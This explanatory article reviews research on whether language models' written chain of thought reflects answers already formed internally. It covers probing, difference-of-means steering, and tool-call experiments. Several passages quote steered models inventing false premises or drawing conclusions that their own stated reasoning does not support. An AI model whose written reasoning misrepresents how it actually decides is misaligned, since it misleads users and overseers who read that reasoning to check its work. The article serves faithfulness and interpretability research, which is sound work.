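# Steering a language model's internal answer and observing whether its written reasoning follows

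## What it means to steer a model's internal answer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or fewer requests, and a smaller line of work applies it to models' answers to questions. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people often read that text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In several models, however, a simple classifier can predict the final answer from the internal numbers before the model has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that pushing those numbers toward the opposite answer on yes-or-no questions often changes the final answer, and that the reasoning may change to support it.

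Researchers disagree about what this result means. One interpretation is that the model reaches its answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. Another is that steering changes what the model treats as true, and the model then reasons honestly from there. Or the answer may normally form as the model writes, or a steered run may reveal little about how the model behaves without steering.

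### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces a chain of thought just as it produces any other text. An instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests, writes a chain of thought when the prompt asks for one. A reasoning model writes a long one by default because its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering.

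Suppose the question is whether Napoleon could have used a telephone. A model might write that Napoleon died in 1821, that Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and then "no". The "no" can depend on the two dates. It can also depend directly on the question, because every token can depend on all the tokens to its left. The order of the words on the page therefore leaves the order of dependence open, and there are several possibilities:

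- question → reasoning → answer
- question → early answer → reasoning → answer
- question → early answer → answer, with the reasoning as a by-product of the early answer

The early answer is the one a researcher can read from the model's internal state before the reasoning starts. If the reasoning alone settles the final answer, changing 1876 to 1776 in the text should turn "no" into "yes". The answer should also change if an early "no" shaped the reasoning and the final answer then follows from the text, although in that case the model wrote the dates partly because of the early "no". If the text is a by-product, changing the date should not affect the final answer.

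The final answer can also depend partly on the text and partly on the early answer, in proportions that vary from question to question. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, point out that a model of this kind could in principle work in any of these ways. They distinguish reasoning, where the model draws the answer from the text, from explaining, where it produces the text to fit a latent answer.

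### Tests that edit the text

Early attempts to tell these arrangements apart altered the model's written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question and interfered with them in four ways.

In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for its answer immediately. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, or none, the rest of the text probably did not produce it. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

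In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One AQuA problem requires finding 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked almost the same as in the cutting test, with AQuA most sensitive to the mistakes and the easiest science questions least sensitive.

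The other two tests examined less obvious explanations of why a chain of thought helps. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning barely reduced accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the phrasing carries a hidden code.

How much written reasoning improved accuracy did not predict how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

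Bao and colleagues ran a related test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found a sharper contrast. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model was right 74% of the time with its own reasoning and 2% of the time after they put random digits into that reasoning. On long addition, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, and correct worked steps did not raise it. A misleading hint in the instructions cut accuracy on addition to 23%. For addition, the instructions therefore influenced the answer far more than the written steps did.

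Such tests measure how much an answer depends on the text, but they do not identify what determines the answer when the text does not. It could be a state that formed before the reasoning began, or a fresh computation from the question at the last moment. Lanham and colleagues named as a key limitation that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal process and check the text against it.

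Editing the written reasoning also cannot distinguish a model that works out its answer in writing from one that writes reasoning to fit an early answer and then follows that reasoning, because in both cases the final answer follows the edited text. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene inside the model and change the early answer without changing the question.

### Reading an answer from the residual stream

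For each token a model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it. In words, the equation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for one layer is:

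new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention also carries this information to later tokens. Something the model computes at the end of the question can therefore influence the answer a hundred words later without appearing in the text, which makes it possible for the written reasoning to be a by-product.

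A researcher can use a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's answer from this vector. To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on many questions, records the vector at the last token before the reasoning starts, and notes which answer the model eventually gives. The probe learns a weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum tends to be high when the answer will be "yes" and low when it will be "no". In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. Their probe converted the sum to a number between 0 and 1 and predicted a tool call at 0.5 or above.

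The usual score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen question that ended in "yes" a higher score than a randomly chosen question that ended in "no". An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC needs no cut-off because it depends only on how the probe ranks the questions.

A high AUC shows that information about the answer is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) makes this point about probing methods in general in *Probing Classifiers*. To test whether the internal signal is a cause, researchers change it and check whether the model's output changes.

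### Adding the vector

The most common recipe for doing so is the difference of means. Average the vectors of all the "yes" cases, average those of all the "no" cases, and subtract:

w = mean of "yes" vectors − mean of "no" vectors

Then, while the model runs, replace the vector x at a chosen layer with

x + α·w

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". Cox and colleagues compute w at the last token before the reasoning, at the layer where their probe has the highest AUC, and add α·w at every token the model writes after that.

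In a two-dimensional example, suppose the "yes" cases average (3, 1) and the "no" cases average (1, 1), so w is (2, 0). The classes differ only along the first axis, where their midpoint is 2. A state at (1.2, 0.8) is below the midpoint, so it is classified as "no". Adding 0.5·w, which is (1, 0), moves it to (2.2, 0.8), which is classified as "yes". The second coordinate, which might represent anything else the model is tracking, doesn't change. With α = 1, steering moves the average "no" case to the average "yes" case.

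How well this works depends on how widely each class spreads around its mean. If the standard deviation along the first axis is 0.5 for each class, the gap of 2 between the means is four standard deviations, and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, the gap is only one standard deviation, and the AUC falls to about 0.76 for normally distributed classes. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, written d′, to measure how separable two classes are along the steering direction.

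There are other ways to build a steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how Activation Addition, which subtracts the vectors of a single pair of contrasting prompts, was followed by Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs. The weights of a trained probe can also serve as the steering direction, but the direction that classifies best does not always affect the model's output most. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, tilts its direction to avoid interference from overlapping features. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) learned directions for "true" and "false" from statements about cities and used them to steer a Llama 2 model's verdicts on Spanish translations. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones, the difference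 of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two kinds of probe had classified the translations about equally well.

The experiments on written reasoning use a much larger α than the toy example. Cox and colleagues raise α as far as 20. Esakkiraja and colleagues use 4, 8 and 12, except for one combination of model and benchmark where they use 10, 20 and 30 because the vectors were much longer. In the toy example, α = 8 would move the state from (1.2, 0.8) to (17.2, 0.8), far past anything the model produces unaided. This effect is exaggerated in the toy example, since w may be short compared with the whole vector in a real model, but a strong push can still disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the answer. Researchers usually check for this with an orthogonal control, an equally long push in an unrelated direction. In the toy example, the control adds 0.5·(0, 2), which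 moves the state to (1.2, 1.8) and leaves the answer at "no". If a real model changes its answer about as often under the control as under w, the changes probably come from general damage to the model.

Even a moderate push can make the intended answer less likely. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour. The push worked on average but had the opposite effect in about a third of cases. This share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst, and steering worked better where the two classes were well separated along w.

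### What a changed answer leaves open

Suppose steering along the direction w changes the model's answer about Napoleon and the telephone from "no" to "yes", and its reasoning now puts the telephone in the eighteenth century. If steering along an orthogonal control direction produces neither change, then w has a causal influence on what the model writes, which a probe could not have shown. The remaining question is which of the possible orders of dependence this demonstrates.

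Three mechanisms could produce this result. Perhaps w carries an early answer, and the model wrote reasoning to fit it. Or w may carry something less specific, such as a general sense that things are in their proper period, which changed the dates the model recalled. The final "yes" would then follow from those dates, without requiring an early answer. Steering could also have changed the answer and the text separately, in which case the false date contributed nothing to the "yes".

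This is harder to sort out because researchers usually add the vector at every token, including those in which the model states its final answer. Part of the effect may come from the vector directly making the word "yes" more likely there. Separating that direct effect from the one that passes through the written reasoning takes further experiments in which only one route can operate. Successful steering also doesn't show that w is the model's only representation of the answer. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a direction that turns refusals on and off may be one of several structures that do so.

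Cases in which the written reasoning contradicts the answer are more informative. If a steered model gives both dates correctly and then answers "yes", the dates did not produce that answer. If it gives a false date and answers "yes", the false date may have produced the answer or merely accompanied it.

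## The case that the answer comes first: yes-or-no questions

Lanham and colleagues called reasoning post-hoc when a model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed. By that standard, a student who sees the answer to an exam problem at a glance and then writes out the derivation because the examiner expects one is also reasoning post-hoc. Her derivation may still be sound, and she might drop her first answer if the steps led to a different one. People who rely on a model's written reasoning have more reason to worry about the stronger claim that the early answer determines the final one, either by shaping the text or by bypassing it.

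Cox and colleagues argue for the stronger claim using questions with only two possible answers. Cox first ran the experiment in 2025 on a single model, Gemma 2 9B, and the 2026 paper extends it to five models. They report that models can often answer the questions without reasoning. A probe can predict the coming answer before the reasoning starts, and pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction changes that answer. The text that models write under this push has the faults one would expect if they had settled on the answer beforehand. These results hold much better on some tasks than on others.

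### The questions and the models

The five models are the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All are instruction-tuned, and all are small models from 2024. They answered questions from four sets:

- **Anachronisms.** Does a sentence mix up historical periods? In one, Ralph talks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.
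- **Logical deduction.** Does a statement follow from a few clues? A blue book is to the right of an orange one, which is to the right of a black one. Is the black book leftmost?
- **Social judgements.** Is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- **Sports.** Is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?

Every prompt included four solved examples with reasoning for the model to copy. The question followed, with two options marked A and B and an instruction to think aloud and finish with a letter. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the model's reasoning. For each set, the researchers used 500 questions to build the probe and another 500 to test it. They sampled the outputs at a temperature of 0.7, so a model could answer the same question differently on different runs.

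They also shuffled the options, so that "yes" was sometimes A and sometimes B, and converted each letter back to its meaning before computing anything. Without the shuffling, a successful probe might have detected only that the model was about to print "B".

The shuffling also helps interpret the steering results. If the added vector only made the letter A more likely, it could change only about half of the answers, because the model would already have chosen A about half the time. To change more than that, the vector has to act on something connected with what "yes" and "no" mean in the question.

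### Answering without the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also measured how much reasoning helped by removing it from the solved examples and telling the models to give only the answer. Averaged over the five models, reasoning raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on logical deduction, nine on sports, one on anachronisms and zero on social judgements. The effect varied a great deal between models. On logical deduction, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90% but left Gemma 2 2B's at 62%. On anachronisms, it lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 78% to 67%.

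They then altered the reasoning itself, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In a removal test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and the words that introduce the final answer. In a wrong-reasoning test, GPT-5 edited the model's reasoning as little as possible, by adding a negation or swapping a word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

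The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models on each task, along with the average benefit of reasoning and the probe scores.

| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social judgements | 0 points | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.993–0.998 |
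| Sports | +9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | +10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.688–0.878 |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its answers and Gemma 2 9B changed 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The removal test is only indirect evidence that the answer forms before the reasoning, though Cox and colleagues treat it as direct. A model that keeps its answer without the text may still have computed it from the question at the last moment. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers after the removal, but the probe predicted its answers only weakly from the state before the reasoning (AUC 0.69). Either the answer formed later, or it was present early in a form that a linear probe at a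 single token misses.

The wrong-reasoning test is a problem for the simplest form of the answer-first view. On anachronisms, where reasoning adds almost nothing and the probes do best, more than half of the answers in every model switched to match the edited text. So a model can have an answer early, without needing reasoning to reach it, and still abandon it when the text supports a different one. Cox and colleagues reply that whether an answer forms early is a separate question from whether something later can override it. The distinction is fair, but it also means that an early answer the probes can read does not amount to a final decision.

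Following the text is not always the better behaviour, either. Cox and colleagues describe a model trained to be helpful and honest that is given an easy question and a scratchpad containing a mistake. It can give the right answer and contradict the scratchpad, or follow the scratchpad and give a wrong answer. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though the written reasoning would then misrepresent how the model reached it.

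### Reading the answer at the colon

The probe is the difference-of-means direction w, computed at the colon that ends the prompt. For each test question, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the model's state and w. The AUC of these scores exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. The researchers chose the layer using the same test-set AUC that they report, which slightly inflates the AUC of the weaker probes but can hardly matter for values near 1.0.

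The probe appears to track the answer the model will give, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answer. The two usually coincide, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right only 67% of the time on anachronisms with reasoning. If half of the sentences contain an anachronism and the model's errors fall evenly on both answers, a perfect detector of anachronisms would predict the model's answers with an AUC of only about 0.67. If all the errors fell on one side, the AUC would be about 0.80. The probe scored 0.988. Some of the apparent errors may be outputs from which no answer could be extracted, which would narrow the gap.

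This is the paper's best evidence that something like an answer exists before the reasoning. The result is especially striking for this model because reasoning made it less accurate, and its internal state at the colon already predicted the answers it would give after reasoning.

Probes have lower AUCs on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues suggest this is because the models compute those answers during the reasoning. They observe that probes generally do worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. This holds only loosely across the four tasks, since sports benefits from reasoning almost as much as logical deduction does, but its probes average an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for logical deduction.

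Within logical deduction the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gains 24 points from reasoning and has the most informative probe (0.88), while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the least informative one (0.69). A simpler explanation for the smaller models may be that they are partly guessing. Gemma 2 2B answers 62% of the two-option questions correctly. If many of its answers depend on random sampling, no earlier state could predict them well, whether or not the model works anything out in the text.

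### Steering away from the right answer

Cox and colleagues kept only the test questions the model had answered correctly and steered it toward the opposite answer. If the correct answer was "yes", they used strengths of 0, −2, −4 and so on down to −20. If it was "no", they used 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. The steering continued through the tokens in which the model states its answer. The runs at strength 0 show how often an answer changes through random sampling alone.

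Starting from correct answers makes the test harder, since the question itself presumably favours the correct answer. It also makes the resulting text easier to assess. Every steered answer is wrong, so any reasoning that leads to it must contain a false premise or a faulty step that a reader can look for.

In every combination of model and task, steering along w changed answers more often than the orthogonal control did. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the same procedure changed answers barely more often than its control did.

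At high steering strengths, the model's outputs deteriorate until no program can extract an answer from them. The researchers dropped any setting that produced fewer than 20 readable answers and ended a series when none were left, so most series ended before the maximum strength of 20. In the 2025 pilot, Cox stopped at 8 because stronger steering often made Gemma's responses too incoherent to grade. The flip rates at high strengths therefore describe only the outputs that remained readable, and they can be based on few cases. If 10 of 20 answers change, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

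### What the control rules out

For the orthogonal control, the researchers drew a new random vector for each question. These vectors also changed many answers, and their flip rate generally levelled off at around 50% as steering strength increased.

Suppose a push damages the model so that it guesses at random on a fraction g of the questions and leaves the rest unaffected. Half of the guesses will match the original answer by luck, so the flip rate is g/2. For example, if the model guesses on 40% of questions, 20% of its answers change. Random guessing cannot raise the flip rate above one half, so a rate well above that requires a push toward a particular answer. Below one half, the evidence is the difference between the flip rates for w and the control at the same strength.

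The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the largest model in each family. Cox and colleagues say this is because the control had less effect in those models, while w worked about as well in every model. They suggest that larger models may represent features more sparsely, so a push in an arbitrary direction disturbs them less. Disruption could therefore account for a larger share of the flips in the smaller models.

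The control used 50 random questions, including some that the model had answered incorrectly, whereas steering along w used only questions it had answered correctly. Wrong answers are probably less stable, so this mismatch is more likely to have raised the control's flip rate than lowered it, and the advantage of w may be larger than it appears.

Cox and colleagues used a random direction as their control, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction is unlikely to correspond to anything the model represents. The control therefore shows only that w has more effect than an arbitrary push of equal length. A harder test would push along a direction that the model does represent but that is unrelated to the answer, such as one that separates formal from casual writing.

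Flip rates also cannot show whether steering changed the answer to a particular question or gave the model a general tendency to answer "yes". The researchers add the same vector for every question and choose its sign to oppose the original answer. A model that had begun to approve of every sentence would have a flip rate of 100% on the questions it first answered "no".

An internal signal for the early answer must predict the final answer and influence it. The vector w does both, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle what w represents. They doubt that the models have a feature meaning "my answer is A". They think it more plausible that w carries a general concept such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", which is enough to determine the answer in the context of a given question. The words most closely associated with some of the vectors, such as "impossible", fit this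 interpretation. On this account, the early answer is the model's judgment about the sentence, and the letter comes later.

### Sorting the steered reasoning

Cox and colleagues sort each steered output by whether its premises are true and whether its answer follows from them.

| | Answer follows from the premises | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
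| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Incoherent reasoning |

They call the last category "hallucination". Sound reasoning should never occur, because true premises and a valid inference cannot produce a wrong answer.

The paper's main example of confabulation is a sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without steering, the model gives a true premise and answers correctly. When steered toward "yes" at strength 8, it writes "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", a false premise that supports its changed answer.

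In one example of non-entailment, the question lists three fruits, states that limes are the cheapest, and asks whether this is plausible. Gemma 2 2B, steered toward "no" at strength 12, correctly repeats that limes are the cheapest and then concludes that the statement is implausible. In another example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly deduces that a sports car is older than a jeep and a wagon, and then agrees that it is the newest.

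Both kinds of error fit the view that the answer comes first. However, confabulation would look the same if steering had changed what the model treats as true and the model had then reasoned honestly.

In the 2025 pilot, Cox had GPT-4 classify 69 of Gemma 2 9B's answers to sports questions, steered at strength 8 in either direction. GPT-4 labelled 34 as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation, and put the remaining four in other categories.

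The examples from the pilot are among the most persuasive evidence for the answer-first view. Asked whether the basketball player De'Aaron Fox could have scored a bicycle kick, the steered model identifies him correctly and then writes that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. Asked whether the American football player Adam Thielen could have got on base, it writes that getting on base is a common action in football. The invented premise is different for each question, and each time it connects that athlete to that action. In a non-entailment case, the model correctly places Wayne Rooney in soccer and touchdowns in American football, and then writes that he could plausibly have thrown a touchdown in the Super Bowl.

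### The larger sample is less tidy

In the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini classified up to 50 steered outputs with flipped answers for each combination of model, task and steering strength. The researchers skipped any combination with fewer than 20 such outputs. For each output, GPT-5-mini received the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the full response. It had to report whether the response contained a false premise and whether the answer would follow if the premises were true.

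The share of incoherent reasoning generally rose with steering strength, and it was consistently higher on logical deduction than on the other tasks. To check the labels, the researchers drew 200 of the classified outputs at random and had GPT-5-mini classify them again. In the first round, that sample contained:

- 108 cases of incoherent reasoning
- 47 of confabulation
- 40 of non-entailment
- 5 of sound reasoning

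More than half of the steered outputs in this sample were therefore incoherent, and fewer than a quarter argued coherently for the wrong answer. The abstract mentions only confabulation and non-entailment as failure modes, but the paper's conclusion acknowledges a considerable amount of incoherent reasoning.

Incoherent outputs are weak evidence, because a badly disrupted model would produce them whether it normally decides early or late. They became more common as steering strength increased, which suggests that disruption is at least part of the cause. Still, in 148 of the 200 cases, the reasoning was either incoherent or did not entail the answer, so whatever moved the answer toward the steered one was not a valid inference from the text. Only 47 cases fit the description of a model inventing a consistent story for a predetermined answer.

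Confabulation appeared in 45% of the pilot's cases and 24% of the later sample's. Several differences may explain the gap. The pilot used one relatively capable model on one fairly easy task at one steering strength, while the later sample mixed five models, four tasks and a range of strengths, including those near the point where outputs become incoherent. The classifiers and their instructions also differed. The published results do not show how much each difference contributed.

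GPT-5-mini gave the same label both times in 163 of the 200 cases, or 81.5%. With categories of these sizes, two unrelated sets of labels would agree about 41% of the time. GPT-5-mini was more consistent on the separate questions, giving the same answer 92% of the time on whether there was a false premise and 89.5% on whether the answer followed.

Of the 37 cases that changed label in the second round, 34 moved into or out of the incoherent category, which grew from 108 to 122 cases. None moved between confabulation, where the text supports the wrong answer, and non-entailment, where the text contradicts it. The distinction that matters most for the answer-first view was therefore stable.

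Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. The five outputs labelled as sound reasoning must be mislabelled, since all the answers were wrong. Other labels are debatable. When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, weakly steered toward "yes", equated it with whistleblowing and approved. The classifier treated this comparison as a false premise and labelled the output a confabulation, but many people would call it a charitable interpretation.

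In a logic question about golfers, the same model wrote "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel". The classifier labelled this confabulation too, because the final answer follows from the second half of the sentence, although the sentence contradicts itself. In a question about three birds, Gemma 2 2B copied both clues correctly, misdescribed which birds each clue was about, and then gave the wrong answer. The classifier labelled this incoherent, but a different reader might have called it non-entailment.

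These examples come from six labelled outputs that Cox and colleagues chose at random. The two confabulations came at a steering strength of only 2, and the two incoherent outputs came at 12 and 14. Six examples are too few to establish a trend, but they agree with the overall results. The best evidence that models argue toward a steered answer probably comes from the weakest steering that still changes the answer, because the model can still write sensible text at those strengths.

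### What changed between the two versions

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, March 2026) reported that steering changed the models' answers in over 50% of cases and significantly outperformed the orthogonal control. The later version, prepared for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, was retitled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Its abstract omits this figure and reports only that steering "often" changes answers, with flip rates substantially above the control's in most combinations of model and task.

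The revised wording is easier to defend. A single flip rate means little because the rate depends on the steering strength, the model and the task, and the rates at the strongest settings exclude unreadable outputs. The over-50% claim mattered to the argument because random guessing can produce a flip rate of at most 50%. Without that claim, the case rests on the gap between w and the control, which is wide in the larger models and narrower in the smaller ones.

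The abstract's other main claims are the same in both versions: probes predict the answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they reason, and steering toward a wrong answer produces confabulation and non-entailment. The new title makes a slightly stronger claim than the old one, because "decoding answers" describes what a probe does, while "post-hoc reasoning" is an interpretation of it.

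### Why a model might decide first

Cox and colleagues also suggest why models might work this way. A model that is already confident gains little from deriving its answer again, and if its output length is limited, it has an incentive to keep its reasoning short and discount steps that contradict its first answer. This habit is useful when the first answer is correct, because the model can recover from a mistake in its reasoning, but when the first answer is wrong, it would lead the model to invent support for that answer or ignore good reasoning against it.

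This would explain why ordinary training might produce post-hoc reasoning without anyone intending it. It is still a conjecture, because none of the experiments varied how much computation the reasoning took or how confident the model was. It also seems to conflict with the results on anachronisms. If the models discounted reasoning that contradicted a confident early answer, they should have resisted the edited text on that task, where their early answers were easiest to detect, but they followed it more there than on any other task.

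### Similar findings from other experiments

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* also found signs of early answers in three model families, where it identified a direction that represents how correct the model considers each option. The signal appears on the last few tokens of an option and on the delimiter after it, so it is present while the model is still reading the question. Steering with this direction caused the models to make up reasoning for the option the researchers had chosen.

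This extends the yes-or-no result, because a push toward "yes" might amount to a general willingness to approve, in which case the same vector would work on any question. With several options and a separate signal for each, the push has to favour one particular answer over the others, which is closer to what people mean when they say a model has an answer in mind. The effect was weaker on questions that require step-by-step mathematics, much as the probes of Cox and colleagues were weaker on logical deduction.

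Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), studied analytical and commonsense questions, where reasoning often helps little or not at all. They found that the written reasoning of instruction-tuned models and reasoning models was often post-hoc. Models distilled from reasoning models, meaning trained to imitate their output, relied heavily on their written reasoning. The training method therefore seems to matter, and the results for five small instruction-tuned models may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

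Some developers also produce reasoning text by giving a model the answer first and asking for the steps that lead to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes how these models tend to work backward from the conclusion, and notes that the text need not look any worse for it. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a model decided early from how convincing its reasoning sounds. In the steering experiments, the faults in the reasoning were visible largely because researchers knew the answers were wrong.

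## The case that the answer comes first: decisions to use a tool

Developers often connect a language model to tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, by listing and describing them in the prompt. If the model writes a request in the expected format, a program runs the tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues extended the answer-first view to the choice of whether to request a tool, and to reasoning models. Cox and colleagues got their main results from small instruction-tuned models answering yes-or-no questions.

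They conclude that a reasoning model can encode its choice of action before it writes any reasoning, and that when steering changes the action, the reasoning often justifies the new one. Tool use suits the question because it is easy to see whether the model wrote a call. The reasons for the choice are also mostly in the prompt, so a reader can check the model's reasoning against the request and the list of tools.

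### The benchmarks and the models

NVIDIA's When2Call benchmark has 3,652 multiple-choice examples and 300 more that a language model grades. Each contains a user's request and a set of tool definitions, which may be empty. The model should call a tool in about 57% of the examples, answer directly in 12%, ask for missing information in 14% and explain that the available tools cannot do the job in 17%. Esakkiraja and colleagues reduced these four actions to two, calling a tool or not, and labelled each example by what the model actually did.

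A second test uses two parts of BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In one part the tools do not match the request, and in the other a straightforward call fulfills it.

The main experiments used two small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which have 4 and 9 billion parameters. The causal evidence comes from steering these two models. The researchers also ran probes on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but did not steer it, because its mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, requires a different steering method.

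### Predicting the action before the reasoning

The researchers recorded the residual stream at nine points in each response, from the last token before the reasoning to the first token after it. The points in between included fixed positions from 5% to 75% of the way through the reasoning. At each point, and at roughly every fourth layer, they trained a separate logistic-regression probe to predict whether the model would call a tool.

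The best probes had an AUC above 0.95 before the first reasoning token in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC fell sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same dip and recovery.

In the two main models, the early probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning predicted the same action more than 80% of the time, and the late probe matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly. When the two probes disagreed, either the early probe was wrong or the model changed its decision while writing. The two probes agreed less often in GPT-OSS-20B.

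Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because the reasoning introduces uncertainty, but it could also result from where they measured. The first and last points each fall at a fixed landmark in every response, whereas the token 5% of the way through could be any word, and the vector there may mostly carry information about the phrase being written.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that probes can mislead by detecting the candidate a model is about to write rather than its eventual answer. They gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its internal state just before it named a wrong candidate. One probe recovered the name the model was about to write 97% of the time, while another recovered the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The pattern did not hold in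 a different test, where the larger Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions and the eventual answer was easier to recover than the next candidate.

At the end of the reasoning, the model is about to write either the call or the first words of a reply, so a probe's near-perfect score there may reflect only the next token. The probes before the reasoning are harder to dismiss, because the next words are generic, such as "The user is asking", and the action is often hundreds of tokens away.

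### Recognising a need and deciding to act

The early probe might still detect something other than a decision, such as the lack of a suitable tool for the request, which is plain from the prompt. A probe that picked this up would predict the model's action well whenever the model behaved sensibly.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares whether a model needs a tool with whether it chooses to use one. A tool counted as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, four models made the wrong choice about using a tool on 27–54% of arithmetic questions and 31–42% of factual ones.

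The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, but their directions were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token of the query, where the model produces its next token. The same was true of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering two of the smaller models along the call direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong choices.

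A model can therefore have an internal signal for the coming call that is distinct from its estimate of whether it needs the tool. These models chose without writing any reasoning, so the result may not hold for the state a reasoning model is in when it starts to think. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues detect an inclination to act as well as facts about the prompt.

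A model's internal state can be a better guide to whether it needs a tool than its written reasoning. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of six models before generation to predict whether a tool was needed, with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.96. When they told the models to reason about the need first, two Llama models often wrote that they intended to call a tool but never wrote a valid call, even though no one was steering them. The larger model's accuracy fell from 83% to 48%.

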